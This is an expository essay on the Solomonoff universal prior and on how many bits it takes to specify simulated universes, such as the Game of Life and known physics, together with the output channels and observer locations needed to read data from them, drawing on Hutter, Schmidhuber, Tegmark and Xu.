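# The universal prior and the output channel of simulated universes

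## The universal prior and the machines that define it

The universal prior is a probability distribution over strings of data. A string's probability is the sum of contributions from every computer program that prints it, and shorter programs contribute more. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) introduced it as a basis for induction, which means predicting what comes next from what has come so far.

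Some programs compute a whole universe from a set of laws and a starting state, and print a record of something that happens there. These programs contribute to the probability of a string of data, and they are weighted by length like all the others. But simulating a universe doesn't by itself pick out a string of data. The online exposition *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* points out that a hypothesis about someone's observations must describe both the universe and the observer's location in it, and both descriptions take up bits.

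### Programs and their weights

Data here means a string of bits, such as 01 or 0110. A program is also a bit string. It sits on the input tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine reads the program and writes bits on an output tape. A universal machine can run any program. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, express this as U(⟨T⟩ω) = T(ω). If the input tape of the universal machine U holds the code ⟨T⟩ for some machine T, followed by any bits ω, then U prints whatever T would have printed on ω alone.

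For this to work, U must be able to detect where the code for T ends, even though the tape has only zeros and ones on it, with no blank to mark the place. U can do this if the code is self-delimiting, meaning that it includes information about its own length. Suppose the description of T is 10110, which is five bits long. Five in binary is 101, which is three bits long. The code then starts with three ones and a zero, followed by 101 and the description itself, giving 1110 101 10110. A machine reading from the left counts three ones before the zero, reads the next three bits as the number five, and stops after five more bits. The overhead here is seven bits, and it grows slowly with the length of the description, reaching only 41 bits for a description of a million bits.

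No complete program in such a code is the beginning of another, so the input tape can begin with at most one complete program. If a fair coin flip sets each bit of the tape, the probability that it begins with a given program p is 2^(−|p|), where |p| is the length of p in bits. This probability is the program's weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, and the weights of all programs add up to at most one.

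The description length of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Most of the literature calls it Kolmogorov complexity. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a string of a thousand 9s with a random thousand-digit number. A short loop prints the first, but the shortest program for the second usually has all thousand digits written out inside it.

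### Strings that end and strings that may go on

There are two versions of the prior, and they differ over whether the data are complete. The halting version covers finished strings:

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that print exactly x and then stop.

The sequence version covers the beginnings of output that may never end:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

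M requires a monotone machine, whose output tape is write-only and moves in one direction, so the machine cannot change a bit after writing it. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) illustrates how this differs from the machines used to define m, which give each program a single output. Its example is a program that outputs 1, then 11, then 111 and so on. A monotone machine allows this, and the program counts towards all of those strings.

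"Minimal" means that the machine has read exactly p when it writes the last bit of x. Without this condition, the sum would count the same program again for every string of unused bits appended to it.

A toy machine with five programs shows the two versions at work. It is far from universal, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Program | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01, then stops | 1/4 |
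| 01 | 010101… without end | 1/4 |
| 10 | 000… without end | 1/4 |
| 110 | 011, then stops | 1/8 |
| 111 | nothing at all | 1/8 |

Only the program 00 prints exactly 01 and stops, so the probability that the data are 01 and complete is m(01) = 1/4. Three programs have output that begins with 01, so the probability that the data start with 01, whatever happens afterwards, is M(01) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 5/8.

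Predictions come from M by ordinary conditioning. After a string x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. In the toy case, M(01) = 5/8 and M(011) = 1/8, so after 01 the next bit is 1 with probability (1/8)/(5/8) = 1/5 and 0 with probability 2/5. The remaining 2/5 belongs to the program that has already stopped. A universal machine also leaves a gap, because some programs stop or run forever without writing anything more. M is therefore a semimeasure, a probability distribution with some of the probability missing. Solomonoff preferred to close the gap by rescaling, which in the toy case gives probability 1/3 for a 1 and 2/3 for a 0. According to Lattimore and colleagues, most later authors have kept the gap for technical convenience.

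The two versions give very different weights to long strings. A program that prints zeros forever has a fixed weight, so M of a string of zeros never falls below that weight, however long the string is. But m of n zeros is about 2^(−K(n)), which tends to zero as n grows, because a program that prints n zeros and stops must encode n. Lattimore and colleagues cite a then-unpublished result that the ratio of m to M tends to zero along every infinite sequence.

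For the same reason, the shorthand "probability is two to the minus description length" is less accurate for M than for m, where it holds up to a constant factor. In *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, Hutter (2003) puts the discrepancy in the exponent for M on the order of the number of bits needed to state the length of x, and warns that 2^(−K(x)) can be a much worse predictor than M.

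Rathmanner and Hutter arrive at M by starting instead from indifference, treating all input tapes of some great length ℓ as equally likely. A program of k bits begins 2^(ℓ−k) of the 2^ℓ tapes, so its share is 2^(−k), and short programs are favoured without this being assumed. They regard this as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor, the maxim that favours the simpler explanation. That may be too generous, because which programs are short depends on the machine that reads them.

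### The same prior as a mixture of hypotheses

M also has a description in which programs stay in the background. A hypothesis, in this description, is a rule ν that gives every string x a probability ν(x) of being how the data begin. The rule may have a gap like M's own, and some program must be able to approach its values from below with ever better estimates. Take all such rules, weight each by its description length, and add:

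ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x).

Hutter reports that ξ and M agree up to a constant factor. Many of the hypotheses involve chance, and although a Turing machine is deterministic, the unread part of its tape can supply the randomness. Troiani and Murfet distinguish programs that fix their output from samplers, which read some code and then use the rest of the tape as random bits. The simplest sampler copies the remaining tape to the output. If its code is 30 bits long, then for any string of n bits exactly one continuation of the tape produces it, so the sampler contributes 2^(−30) · 2^(−n), which is the fair-coin probability of the string with a weight of 2^(−30). A universe whose laws involve chance can enter the sum in the same way.

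When the universal prior is written as a mixture of hypotheses, prediction follows Bayes' rule. Observing data x multiplies the weight of each hypothesis ν by ν(x), the probability it assigns to x, so a hypothesis that gives x probability zero drops out. The forecast for the next bit is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts under the new weights.

The weights of hypotheses are less firmly settled than the probabilities of strings. If one hypothesis is an even blend of two others, weights of one third on each of the three produce the same overall distribution as weights of one half on each of the other two and none on the blend. *A Technical Introduction* uses this freedom to replace 2^(−K(ν)) with the chance that a random tape begins with any code for ν, long or short, which makes the mixture equal M exactly. According to the paper, however, a change of universal machine can shift these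 new weights by more than any constant factor. So "the weight of a universe" means little until one says what is being weighed. A particular program on a particular machine does have an unambiguous weight, 2 to the minus its length.

### What holds for every universal machine

Everything so far depends on the choice of universal machine, and there are infinitely many. The invariance theorem limits how much this choice matters. A universal machine U can run any program written for another, V, if an interpreter for V is placed before the program, and the interpreter has a fixed length, say c bits. Hence K on U exceeds K on V by at most c for every string, and M on U is at least 2^(−c) times M on V. The same argument works in the other direction, so changing the machine changes m and M by at most a constant factor. *Realism about the external world* (2026) draws the practical rule that any numerical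 probability in this field holds only up to such a factor. The theorem does not limit how large the factor can be for a given pair of machines, which matters a good deal for short strings.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, contrasts the proposal with the mainstream Bayesian position that a prior expresses inductive assumptions nobody can justify in an absolute sense. On that position there is no universal prior, and he takes this to be the relevant point. The theorems below are compatible with his view because they show what follows from the choice of a machine without justifying that choice.

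The most useful of them is dominance. For any monotone machine T and any string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−|⟨T⟩|) · P_T(x),

where P_T(x) is the chance that T's output begins with x when its tape holds random bits. The reason takes one line: with probability 2^(−|⟨T⟩|) the random tape of U happens to start with the code for T, and from there on U prints what T prints. A rival predictor with a code of 1,000 bits may give the data a higher probability than M does, but never by a factor of more than 2^1000, however long the data run. Hutter credits Levin with the underlying existence result, and also with repairing a flaw in Solomonoff's original definition.

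Troiani and Murfet apply dominance to statistical models with continuous parameters, even though M is a sum over discrete programs. They build a fixed machine that picks a parameter region at random, narrows it as the data lengthen, and samples each new item from the model at the region's centre. Under some regularity conditions, the probability this machine gives to any data stays within a factor of e^(π²/6), about 5.2, of the probability the model gives after averaging over all its parameters. The probability M gives to the data can therefore be lower than the model's by at most a constant factor.

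Dominance also leads to the bound on prediction error. Suppose the data come from a computable source μ, and compare the probability that M gives to a 0 at each step with the true one. Square the difference, take its expected value, and add up over all steps, forever. The total is at most

(ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) + O(1),

where K(μ) is the description length of the source and O(1) is a constant that does not depend on it. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) has the general form: a predictor that dominates μ with weight w has a total error of at most ½ ln(1/w), and w = 2^(−K(μ)) gives the figure above. (Rathmanner and Hutter have K(μ) ln 2 without the half, because they add the errors for both possible next bits.) For a source of 1,000 bits the total is about 347, leaving the constant aside. The expected number of steps at which M is off by 0.1 or more is then below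 35,000, out of infinitely many. A cap of this kind holds whatever the misleading programs contain, agents included.

The bound does not determine when the errors occur. Rathmanner and Hutter show that after n ones in a row, the probability that M assigns to a zero next is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. This probability does not shrink smoothly as n grows. It is higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a program that prints a million ones and then a zero is shorter than one that must specify an arbitrary number like 982,093.

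The bound also does not apply when the source is not computable. Lattimore and colleagues study sequences in which every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary. Although the pattern is obvious, for some of these sequences the probability M gives to the correct even bit does not converge to one. It does converge for the rescaled version of M, so the missing probability, which seldom matters elsewhere, determines convergence here.

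No algorithm can compute M. One can approach M(x) from below by running all programs side by side and adding the weight of each one whose output begins with x. But at any moment, some programs that are still running may yet print x, and there is no general way to find out which will. Replacing M with a semimeasure that an algorithm can compute to any desired accuracy would lose the guarantees, since Hutter's paper includes the result that no such semimeasure dominates all computable distributions. In practice, calculations therefore give lower bounds on M(x). A program of L bits that prints x establishes that M(x) is at least 2^(−L), but there may always be an undiscovered shorter program that would raise this bound.

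## Writing a universe as a program and counting its bits

A program that computes a universe needs a law and a starting state. The program applies the law repeatedly to compute each state of the universe from the one before. If the law leaves some outcomes to chance, the program also needs a source for those outcomes, called noise. Each of these parts adds bits to the program, which lowers its weight.

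### The Game of Life

The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway in 1970, is simple enough that we can count the bits by hand. Its space is an infinite grid of square cells, each live or dead, and its time runs in steps. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, a dead cell with exactly three becomes live, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

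The law must specify a cell's next state in 18 cases, since the cell is either live or dead and has between zero and eight live neighbours. A table with one bit per case takes 18 bits. The program also needs a simulator that reads this table and updates the grid. The simulator's length depends on the universal machine, but it is the same for every starting state.

Starting states vary much more in how many bits they need. The R-pentomino is a group of five live cells that fits in a three-by-three square, so nine bits describe it, plus a few to give the size of the square. From this start, the grid changes in an irregular-looking way for 1,103 steps. It then settles into small groups that stand still or blink, while six gliders, patterns that travel diagonally, move away. The program needs no extra bits to produce this debris. By contrast, a 1,000-by-1,000 square of cells with random contents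 usually takes about a million bits to describe, because most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. The same square filled with the binary digits of pi takes far fewer, since a short program computes pi.

### Our own history as the output of a program

In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber (1997) treated the real universe in the same way. He assumed that time runs in discrete steps and that a finite number of bits describes each state. His programs print a series of states separated by commas, starting with the big bang. Programs and output both use three symbols (0, 1 and the comma), so each symbol in a program divides the program's weight by three.

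Almost all such histories are incompressible, because there are 3^n strings of n symbols but far fewer short programs. Fewer than one string in 59,000 has a program more than ten symbols shorter than itself. Our history seems to be an exception, because every electron appears to behave like every other and dropped objects always fall to the floor.

A short program could therefore have produced our history so far. Many long programs could have too, but most of them would go on to print something different. To choose between them, Schmidhuber proposed using the universal prior as the probability of each history. He then applied the coding theorem, by which the shortest program for a string accounts for the string's whole probability up to a constant factor. So a short program is probably computing our universe, and the future will probably stay regular.

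This conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Someone who gave every possible history the same probability would expect pure noise from the next moment onwards, however orderly the past had been. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, tried to justify the choice of prior by assuming that we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program up to some great length. But this repeats the argument from equally likely input tapes, with universes in place of strings, and it still takes the machine as given.

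Schmidhuber later weakened the assumption of a standard universal prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). He required only a distribution that a finite description can specify, and he allowed machines that revise their output. He showed that any universe without a short description still has a low probability.

### How long the laws of physics are

Hutter roughly estimated the length of a program for known physics. He allowed one page for the equations of the standard model of particle physics and of gravity, including their twenty or so measured constants, a second page to define the symbols, and a third for the underlying mathematics of numbers and sets. He guessed that turning these three pages into a working C program would bring the total to about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes. He conjectured that the shortest program might be only a tenth as long.

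The two figures, 160,000 bits and 16,000 bits, give weights that differ by a factor of 2^144,000, so the estimate can't be used to calculate the weight of our universe. Hutter himself called it a quick rule-of-thumb guess. He noted that the combined axioms are probably inconsistent, that it isn't clear how to get from them to a simulation, and that the theory doesn't predict the outcomes of random events. His page count also has no separate entry for the starting state. The estimate does make it plausible that the laws are short compared with ordinary data, since even his larger figure is a hundredth the size of a two-megabyte photograph.

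Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, argued that the description of the starting state could also be very short. Cosmologists usually model the early universe as nearly uniform, with small fluctuations whose statistics are the same everywhere and in every direction. A single function of distance describes those statistics. Tegmark assumed that the early state was this simple but didn't prove it. His reason was that something like the vacuum state of a complete field theory would need no description beyond the theory itself.

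### Long computations and large numbers

A program's weight depends only on its length, not on its running time. A Life program that takes a trillion years to write its next bit has the same weight as a program of the same length that takes a second. As Schmidhuber pointed out, the inhabitants of a simulated universe couldn't notice the difference, because their own clocks are part of the simulation. He later reconsidered ignoring time, and *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) proposes a different prior that takes speed into account.

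Large numbers also take few bits if they have a short description. A program that runs Life for a set number of steps and then stops must specify that number. An arbitrary 100-digit number takes about 332 bits, but 10^(10^100) takes only a short expression, even though nobody could write out all its digits in the observable universe. A program can therefore simulate an enormous region for an enormous time while adding very few bits to its length.

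This is why it can take fewer bits to simulate everything from the beginning than to simulate one planet. A program that starts with the planet as it is today has to contain the shape of its coasts, the state of its weather and the contents of its libraries, as well as whatever arrives from outside, such as sunlight and meteorites. A program that starts at the big bang contains the laws and a simple early state, and the planet forms as the program runs. The same is true on a small scale in the Game of Life. After 1,103 steps the R-pentomino has turned into 116 live cells scattered over the grid, and a list of their positions would take hundreds of bits. The starting pattern takes nine bits and the number 1,103 takes eleven, plus a little overhead.

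Tegmark stated the general principle that a part can contain more information than the whole. A short program can list all the numbers between 0 and 1 to any precision, while a typical number in that range has infinitely many digits and no pattern. According to Tegmark, the present state of the universe needs hardly more bits to describe than the early state, because the program for the present state is the program for the early state plus a routine that applies the laws of physics. *Law without law* (2017) likewise states that the computation would be immense and the program very simple.

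Schmidhuber took this further and observed that computing all universes takes a shorter program than computing almost any single one. The program goes through all possible programs, running each for a few steps at a time, but its output mixes all their histories together. To pick out our history, we have to specify which program in the list is ours, and Hutter noted that this takes about as many bits as a physical theory of our universe.

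### The cost of chance

There are two ways to write a universe whose laws involve chance. The program can carry the outcomes with it, using short codes for likely outcomes and long codes for unlikely ones. An outcome of probability p then costs about log₂(1/p) bits. Alternatively, the program can state only the probabilities. It then counts towards the observed data o in proportion to the probability P(o) that it assigns to them. Hutter gives the total cost in this case, leaving aside a term for the observer, as

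Length(Q) + |log₂ P(o)|,

where Q is the program for the probabilities. The two methods come to the same thing, because multiplying a weight by P(o) has the same effect as adding |log₂ P(o)| bits to the program.

These bits soon outnumber those needed for the laws. If each cell in a million-cell region of the Game of Life has a 1 per cent chance of flipping after each step, recording which cells flipped takes about 0.08 bits per cell, or about 81,000 bits per step. Recording two steps of noise therefore takes as many bits as Hutter's larger figure for all of known physics.

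Only outcomes that affect the data reduce the total weight of the programs that print it. If the printed string is the same whichever way a coin lands, the program with heads and the program with tails both print it. Each has half the weight there was before the toss, so the total is unchanged.

Some of the apparent noise may not be random. Hutter compares two theories of a string that begins 110010010000. The theory that it records fair coin flips is very simple but needs one bit for every bit of data. The correct theory, that it is the binary expansion of pi, needs a longer program but no extra bits for the data. If the pi program is 500 bits longer, the pi theory gives the shorter total description once the string exceeds 500 bits. Schmidhuber has suggested that the apparent randomness of all quantum events could likewise come from a short pseudorandom generator, a program whose output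 only looks random.

The universal prior doesn't favour this suggestion in advance, even though every particular noisy history has a tiny weight. Dai (2000) explained why in *Re: on formally describable universes and measures*, a mailing-list reply to Schmidhuber. Suppose a program for the laws has L bits and, like the samplers in the previous section, reads its random outcomes from the rest of the input tape. After n coin flips, each history has weight 2^(−L−n), but there are 2^n such histories, so together they still have weight 2^(−L). A program that treats the rest of the tape as the code for a pseudorandom generator is probably slightly longer than L bits, so it starts with slightly less weight. The data can still favour a generator, but only if one exists that reproduces them in fewer bits.

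Tegmark avoids the extra bits for noise in another way, by adopting the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome occurs in some branch of the universe. The law then involves no chance, so the program for the whole universe stays short. Ćirković, in *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* (2001), replied that physics deals with the information within a branch, which remains large. He also argued that the whole is simple only if the branches are isolated from one another and no process, such as black hole evaporation, violates the quantum law of evolution. Even if Tegmark is right about the whole, a program that prints the record of one branch must still specify which branch, and this takes as many bits as the noise did.

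### An objection from coin flips

Users of an online forum debated whether real coin flips refute the universal prior. The Born rule, the quantum-mechanical law for the probabilities of outcomes, gives each side of a fair quantum coin a probability of one half at every flip. The post *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* imagines an observer who has seen a million flips that look random. Any program that fits the data already contains the bits needed to produce those flips, so under the universal prior the next thousand flips should be more likely to be all heads than any particular irregular sequence. Real coins show no such preference for simple patterns. A follow-up, *Born rule or universal prior?*, repeated the challenge and drew many replies.

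The main reply was that fair coin flipping is a very simple hypothesis, so the prior gives it a high weight. A program that records n flips and then switches to heads forever must also encode when the switch happens, which takes K(n) bits. For a typical n near a million, that is about 20 bits or more. If the two programs are otherwise equally long, the switch has odds of roughly one in a million. M does give a thousand heads far more probability than any particular irregular sequence, as the post claims. But there are so many irregular sequences that together they have nearly all of the probability, so an experimenter would expect to see one of them.

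One participant objected that some numbers have much shorter descriptions than others. The number 3^^^^3, in a notation for repeatedly iterated powers, is unimaginably large but takes only six characters to write. An observer who has seen exactly that many fair flips should perhaps expect a switch a little more than usual. However, the sum of 2^(−K(n)) over all n is at most one, so moments with such short descriptions must be rare. The error bound from the previous section also limits the total prediction error, and this limit is low because a fair coin has a short description.

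Years later, a participant revived the argument in a new form. He suggested that someone could flip a coin a moderate number of times, search for short programs that reproduce the result, and treat failure to find any as evidence against the universal prior. The reply was that anyone who moved from the universal prior to the uniform one on such evidence must have started with a mixture of the two, which is itself a universal prior. He then withdrew the argument and explained that he had pictured the prior as a mixture of deterministic programs that print infinite strings. That mixture leaves out the samplers, which have most of the weight when the data are random.

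### Universes that print nothing

These are counts of the bits needed to compute a universe, but the universal prior gives probability to the strings that programs print. A program can contain the Life rule and the R-pentomino and update the grid forever without writing on the output tape. It then adds nothing to the probability of any data, like the program 111 on the toy machine. Schmidhuber's programs print every state in full, but this comes from his definition of a universe, not from its laws. The Life rule determines which cells are live at each step, but not which of them the program prints or in what order.

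## Adding an output channel and counting its bits

A program that only simulates a universe lacks an output channel, which is a rule for which features of the universe to print and in what order. Data are a single line of bits, but one state of the Game of Life is an infinite two-dimensional grid, so even a program that printed the whole grid would need a rule for ordering the cells. Most data record only a small part of any universe, so the channel usually has to leave out nearly everything.

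*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) gives examples of output channels for the Game of Life. A program might read one cell at regular intervals, report whether a particular pattern is present in a particular region, or print the parity of the number of live cells (1 if odd, 0 if even).

These channels produce different data from the same universe. Suppose the R-pentomino starts in a three-by-three square whose rows are 011, 110 and 010, where 1 marks a live cell. The first six states, including the start, have 5, 6, 7, 9, 8 and 9 live cells.

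| Channel | Data from the first six states |
|---|---|
| The centre cell of the square, at every step | 100000 |
| The top right cell of the square, at every second step | 101 |
| Whether the square contains a full row of three live cells | 010100 |
| The parity of the number of live cells | 101101 |

The four programs share a law and a starting pattern, so any difference in their weights comes from the channel. Someone who knew the law and the pattern still couldn't predict the next bit of data without knowing which channel produced it.

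Xu guesses that a simple output channel, such as "read this cell every so many steps", takes about two bytes to describe. He assumes that the cell is one of the easiest to specify and that the interval is a number with a short description.

### Two programs, one for the universe and one for the observer

Hutter gave the idea a precise form. His universe program q runs on a universal machine, written UTM, and prints a string that encodes everything that happens in the universe. He suggests picturing this string as the file of a high-resolution 3D film that starts at the big bang. A second program s reads the file and prints the observations o:

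o = UTM(s, UTM(q)).

The observer program s is an output channel. Hutter's standard observer is a video camera, either fixed to the Earth or mounted on a robot, because a camera avoids disputes about how to model a human being. For a camera, s must contain its location, the direction it points and how it turns light into bits. If the camera is part of a computable universe, then recording is computable too, so some program s can extract the record, although this doesn't guarantee that s is short.

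The machine can start producing the data before it has finished computing the universe. Whenever s needs a bit of the film that q has not yet written, the machine runs q until that bit appears and then returns to s. If q never writes the bit, the data stop there.

Many pairs of programs reproduce any given set of past observations. Hutter's rule is to select the pair with the smallest total

Length(q) + Length(s)

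and to use it to forecast the observations that come next. He calls q alone a theory of everything and the pair a complete theory of everything.

The pair becomes a single program in the universal prior once we add a fixed routine that runs s on the output of q. The machine must also detect where q ends, which takes 37 extra bits for a q of 160,000 bits with the self-delimiting code from the first section. If c is the total number of bits for all such overhead, the pair has weight 2^(−Length(q) − Length(s) − c), and M gives the observations at least that probability.

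Hutter applies the rule to the dispute over whether the planets circle the Earth or the Sun. His data are all the astronomical tables available in 1600, which record positions in the sky as seen from Earth. An Earth-centred model describes these positions almost directly, so its channel is short. A Sun-centred model needs a longer channel, because s must convert positions around the Sun into directions seen from a moving Earth. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the Sun-centred one would be better only if it saved more bits in q than it added in s.

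Neither model was perfect, so Hutter adds a table of corrections, b, to the program. The total is then Length(q) + Length(b) + Length(s). The more accurate model needs a shorter table, so he considers the Sun-centred model clearly superior.

### Why the channel has to count

If only the length of q mattered, the best theory of the universe would be absurd. Hutter illustrates this with the infinite string made by writing the counting numbers in binary, one after another. The string begins 11011100101, from 1, 10, 11, 100 and 101, and a very short program prints it.

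Every finite string of bits occurs somewhere in this sequence, because putting a 1 in front of any string makes it a counting number in binary. If a finite string encodes the history of our universe so far, then that string is in the sequence too, and a program of perhaps a few hundred bits has "computed" our universe.

However, the program predicts nothing, because our history occurs in the sequence followed by every possible future, including the one we expect. To get a forecast, we must specify our place in the sequence, which takes as many bits as the short program seemed to save. For example, the string 10110100 is the number 180 in binary, so a channel could find it by printing the 180th number in the list. But then the channel has to contain the number 180, which in binary is the same string it was supposed to find.

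Hutter concludes that, for a whole universe, this moves the theory from the shortest to the longest once its length includes s. If our history follows simple laws, though, the number that marks its place also has a short description, which s can use. But that description is a program for the laws of physics, so it would be simpler to use it as q and leave out the counting numbers.

The program from the previous section that runs all programs is a less extreme case. Hutter arranges their outputs in an infinite table, with one row per program and one column per output bit. He reads the table in a diagonal zigzag, so every bit of every computable universe appears after a finite number of steps. Without an output channel, this program also predicts nothing.

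A channel for it has three parts. A short routine r finds the row that belongs to a chosen program, the program q specifies which row, and the original observer program s reads the data from that row. The combined channel is rqs, so the total length of the theory is

Length(q) + Length(s) + a constant.

The constant covers r and the program that runs all the others.

The division between universe and channel is therefore partly a matter of convention. The ordinary theory puts the laws of physics in q, and the theory that runs all programs puts them in the channel, but their total bit counts differ only by a constant. The program s can also ignore the universe and list the data. Hutter remarks that one might try to argue that a non-trivial q in the best pair is evidence for an objective reality, but his own construction weakens this argument because it can always move q into the channel for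 a fixed number of bits. A calculation that compares universe programs without their channels, or channels without their universes, can give almost any answer.

### The cost of a location

How many bits does it take to point to one observer in our universe? Hutter makes a rough count by numbering things in order. There are about 10^11 galaxies with about 10^11 stars each. Stars last about five billion years on average and the universe is 14 billion years old, so he puts the number of stars that have ever existed at three times the present number. If the program numbers them by the date they formed, the Sun's number takes

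log₂(3 × 10^11 × 10^11) ≈ 75 bits.

Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking out one person from seven billion takes 33. Stating where and when the channel reads then takes 111 bits in all.

Hutter admits that the factor of three is crude, but it hardly matters because the number of bits depends on the logarithm of the number of stars. If there have been a thousand times as many stars as he assumed, the Sun's number takes only about ten more bits. His figures cover the visible universe, and he notes that according to inflation, a theory of the very early universe, the whole universe is vastly larger. Even if it contains 10^100 times as many stars, the Sun's number takes only about 332 more bits. In an infinite universe, though, no fixed number of bits is enough for every location.

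Hutter calls the number of extra bits tiny and uses this to defend theories in which we occupy a random spot in an enormous universe. Such theories lengthen s by a few dozen or a few hundred bits, but they can shorten q or the table of errors by far more.

But the 111 bits are only part of the channel. The numbering works only if the program can already identify stars, and a film of the universe at the level of particles and fields doesn't label stars or people. The channel therefore needs a test that separates stars from other clouds of gas and dates their formation, and further tests for planets and people. Once it has found the right person or camera, it must locate the sensor or nerve that carries the data and specify which physical states count as 0 and which as 1. The total length of these instructions is the decoding length, d.

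Hutter mentions that a program could use coordinates in space and time instead of numbering stars and people. For a region the size of the observable universe, coordinates accurate to the metre and the second take about 330 bits, and accuracy to a billionth of a metre adds about 90 more. The program then doesn't need tests for stars and people, but it still needs bits for decoding. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so a channel that kept reading the same point in space would lose the camera almost at once. The channel needs a rule for following the camera and a rule for turning the sensor's states into bits.

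Neither Hutter nor Xu gives a value for d in our universe. Hutter explicitly leaves out the observer's powers of perception when he counts the bits needed to specify the observer's location. Xu considers a program that predicts what someone will type next by simulating the universe and picking out the typing, and he expects the procedure for picking it out to be very complicated. These positions are compatible because it can be hard to specify which events count as typing even when it is easy to state where the person is.

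The number of bits needed for decoding also affects how much of the universe is worth simulating. Xu compares programs that simulate the typist and the immediate surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe. The smaller simulations need much longer starting states, for the reasons given in the previous section, but a person is easier to pick out of a simulation built around them. Xu thinks that simulating the whole universe could still give the shortest total length, but he doesn't claim to have shown it.

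### When a universe is shorter than a list

Suppose that a camera has recorded a million bits of data. One program that prints them simply contains them, and its length is about a million bits, plus a short instruction to print and 41 bits to mark where the data end. Another program simulates our universe and reads the camera's record from it. With Hutter's larger estimate of 160,000 bits for known physics, and ignoring small overheads, its length is

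160,000 + 111 + d.

The universe program and the list are equally long when the decoding instructions take d = 839,889 bits, or about 105 kilobytes. The universe program has more weight when d is smaller. For example, if d is 100,000 bits, the program's total length is 260,111 bits and it has 2^739,889 times the weight of the list. The decoding instructions then take about 900 times as many bits as the location. If d is 900,000 bits, the total is 1,060,111 bits and the list has more weight.

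The result depends much more on d than on the other two terms. The number of bits needed to specify the location could be ten times larger without visibly changing the result. Replacing 160,000 bits with the 16,000 that Hutter conjectured would raise the break-even point by about a sixth, to 983,889 bits. Since nobody knows whether d is a thousand bits or a million, the example can't establish that the universe program wins for this amount of data.

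If the universe is deterministic, each further bit from the camera makes the list one bit longer but doesn't lengthen the universe program. The universe program therefore becomes shorter than the list once the record exceeds 160,111 + d bits. An uncompressed high-definition video frame has about 50 million bits, so a camera would pass this point within the first frame even if d were ten million.

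A plain list is longer than necessary, however, because camera data are full of patterns, such as large areas of nearly the same colour, that ordinary compression programs exploit without simulating any physics. If compression halves the million bits, the universe program must be shorter than 500,000 bits and the break-even value of d falls to 339,889. A real calculation would have to compare the universe program with the shortest other program that prints the same data, which no algorithm can find in general.

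The example also ignores noise. The formula for noise in the previous section left out the observer, and Hutter's full version is

Length(Q) + Length(S) + |log₂ P(o)|.

The added program S gives the probability of each observation within a history. To find P(o), we multiply this by the probability Q gives to the history and sum over all histories.

Some of this noise comes from the camera. Suppose each point of the image takes eight bits and the last bit is random. One eighth of the record, or 125,000 bits, is then noise that no law of physics predicts. The list already contains these bits, but the universe program doesn't, so the break-even value of d falls to 714,889. As the record gets longer, the universe program's advantage over the list grows by only seven bits for every eight bits of data.

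The rest of the noise is harder to estimate. Hutter's figure of 111 bits applies only if the program has produced our Sun, our planet and the people on it. If the laws are probabilistic, the program produces different stars and observers each time it runs with different random bits. P(o) then includes the probability that the chosen location contains a camera and that the camera records exactly these data. If this probability is low enough, a universe program with a short Q and a short S can still have less weight than a compressed list.

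The channel s can ignore the universe and list the data, so the shortest channel from any universe to a million bits of data is never much longer than a million bits. If decoding the camera's record took two million bits, the shortest channel would instead contain the data and not use the simulated universe.

### Every universe with every channel

A reader of Xu's post asked in a comment what "the output" of a program that simulates a universe is. For the Game of Life, the reader suggested that it could be a row-by-row scan of the grid once it has stopped changing, or all the states in order from start to finish. The reader thought that agents living on the grid would have little influence over the data in either case, which would be a problem for Xu's post because it is about such agents. The reader also wondered whether Xu meant that the program prints a bit only when the inhabitants choose,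 and couldn't see how a short program would do that.

Xu replied that a program that simulates a universe must also specify an output channel. He answered "All of the above" when asked which of the two outputs he meant. The prior covers all possible programs, so every computable universe is paired with every computable channel. The combinations differ only in complexity, which determines their weight.

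The universal prior includes every computable way of reading output from a universe, so nobody has to justify choosing one. The final state and the full history are two of infinitely many channels, and each contributes probability to the strings it prints. A channel that waits for the inhabitants to give a certain signal is also computable, but the program needs bits to describe the signal.

We can write the sum for a single universe. The universe program q contributes to the probability that the data begin with x by

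2^(−Length(q) − c) · Σ 2^(−Length(s)),

where the sum runs over all minimal channels s that print data beginning with x when they read the universe of q. "Minimal" has the same meaning as in the first section, so no channel in the sum is the beginning of another, and the sum is at most one. However many channels a universe has, it can't contribute more than 2^(−Length(q) − c) to any string. Adding the contributions of all universe programs gives the part of M(x) that comes from simulated universes. Programs that print x without simulating anything supply the rest.

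The sum can be larger than its biggest term. Suppose the shortest channel from a universe to x has 200 bits, and a thousand others have 210 bits each. Each of the others has 1/1,024 of the shortest channel's weight, so together they nearly double the universe's contribution. This can happen when a universe contains many copies of the same record. Picking one file out of a billion takes about 30 bits. If a million of those files are identical, a million channels print the same data, and together they have the same weight as a single channel that needs only about 10 bits to pick the file.

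Hutter's rule keeps only the shortest pair, and he warns that this can go wrong. Some programs that fit the past equally well agree with the shortest one's predictions, but nearly as many make completely different predictions. He expects this to matter rarely in practice, though it can in theory. His remedy is to keep every theory that fits the observations and weight each by its length. The universal prior does this with both universes and channels.

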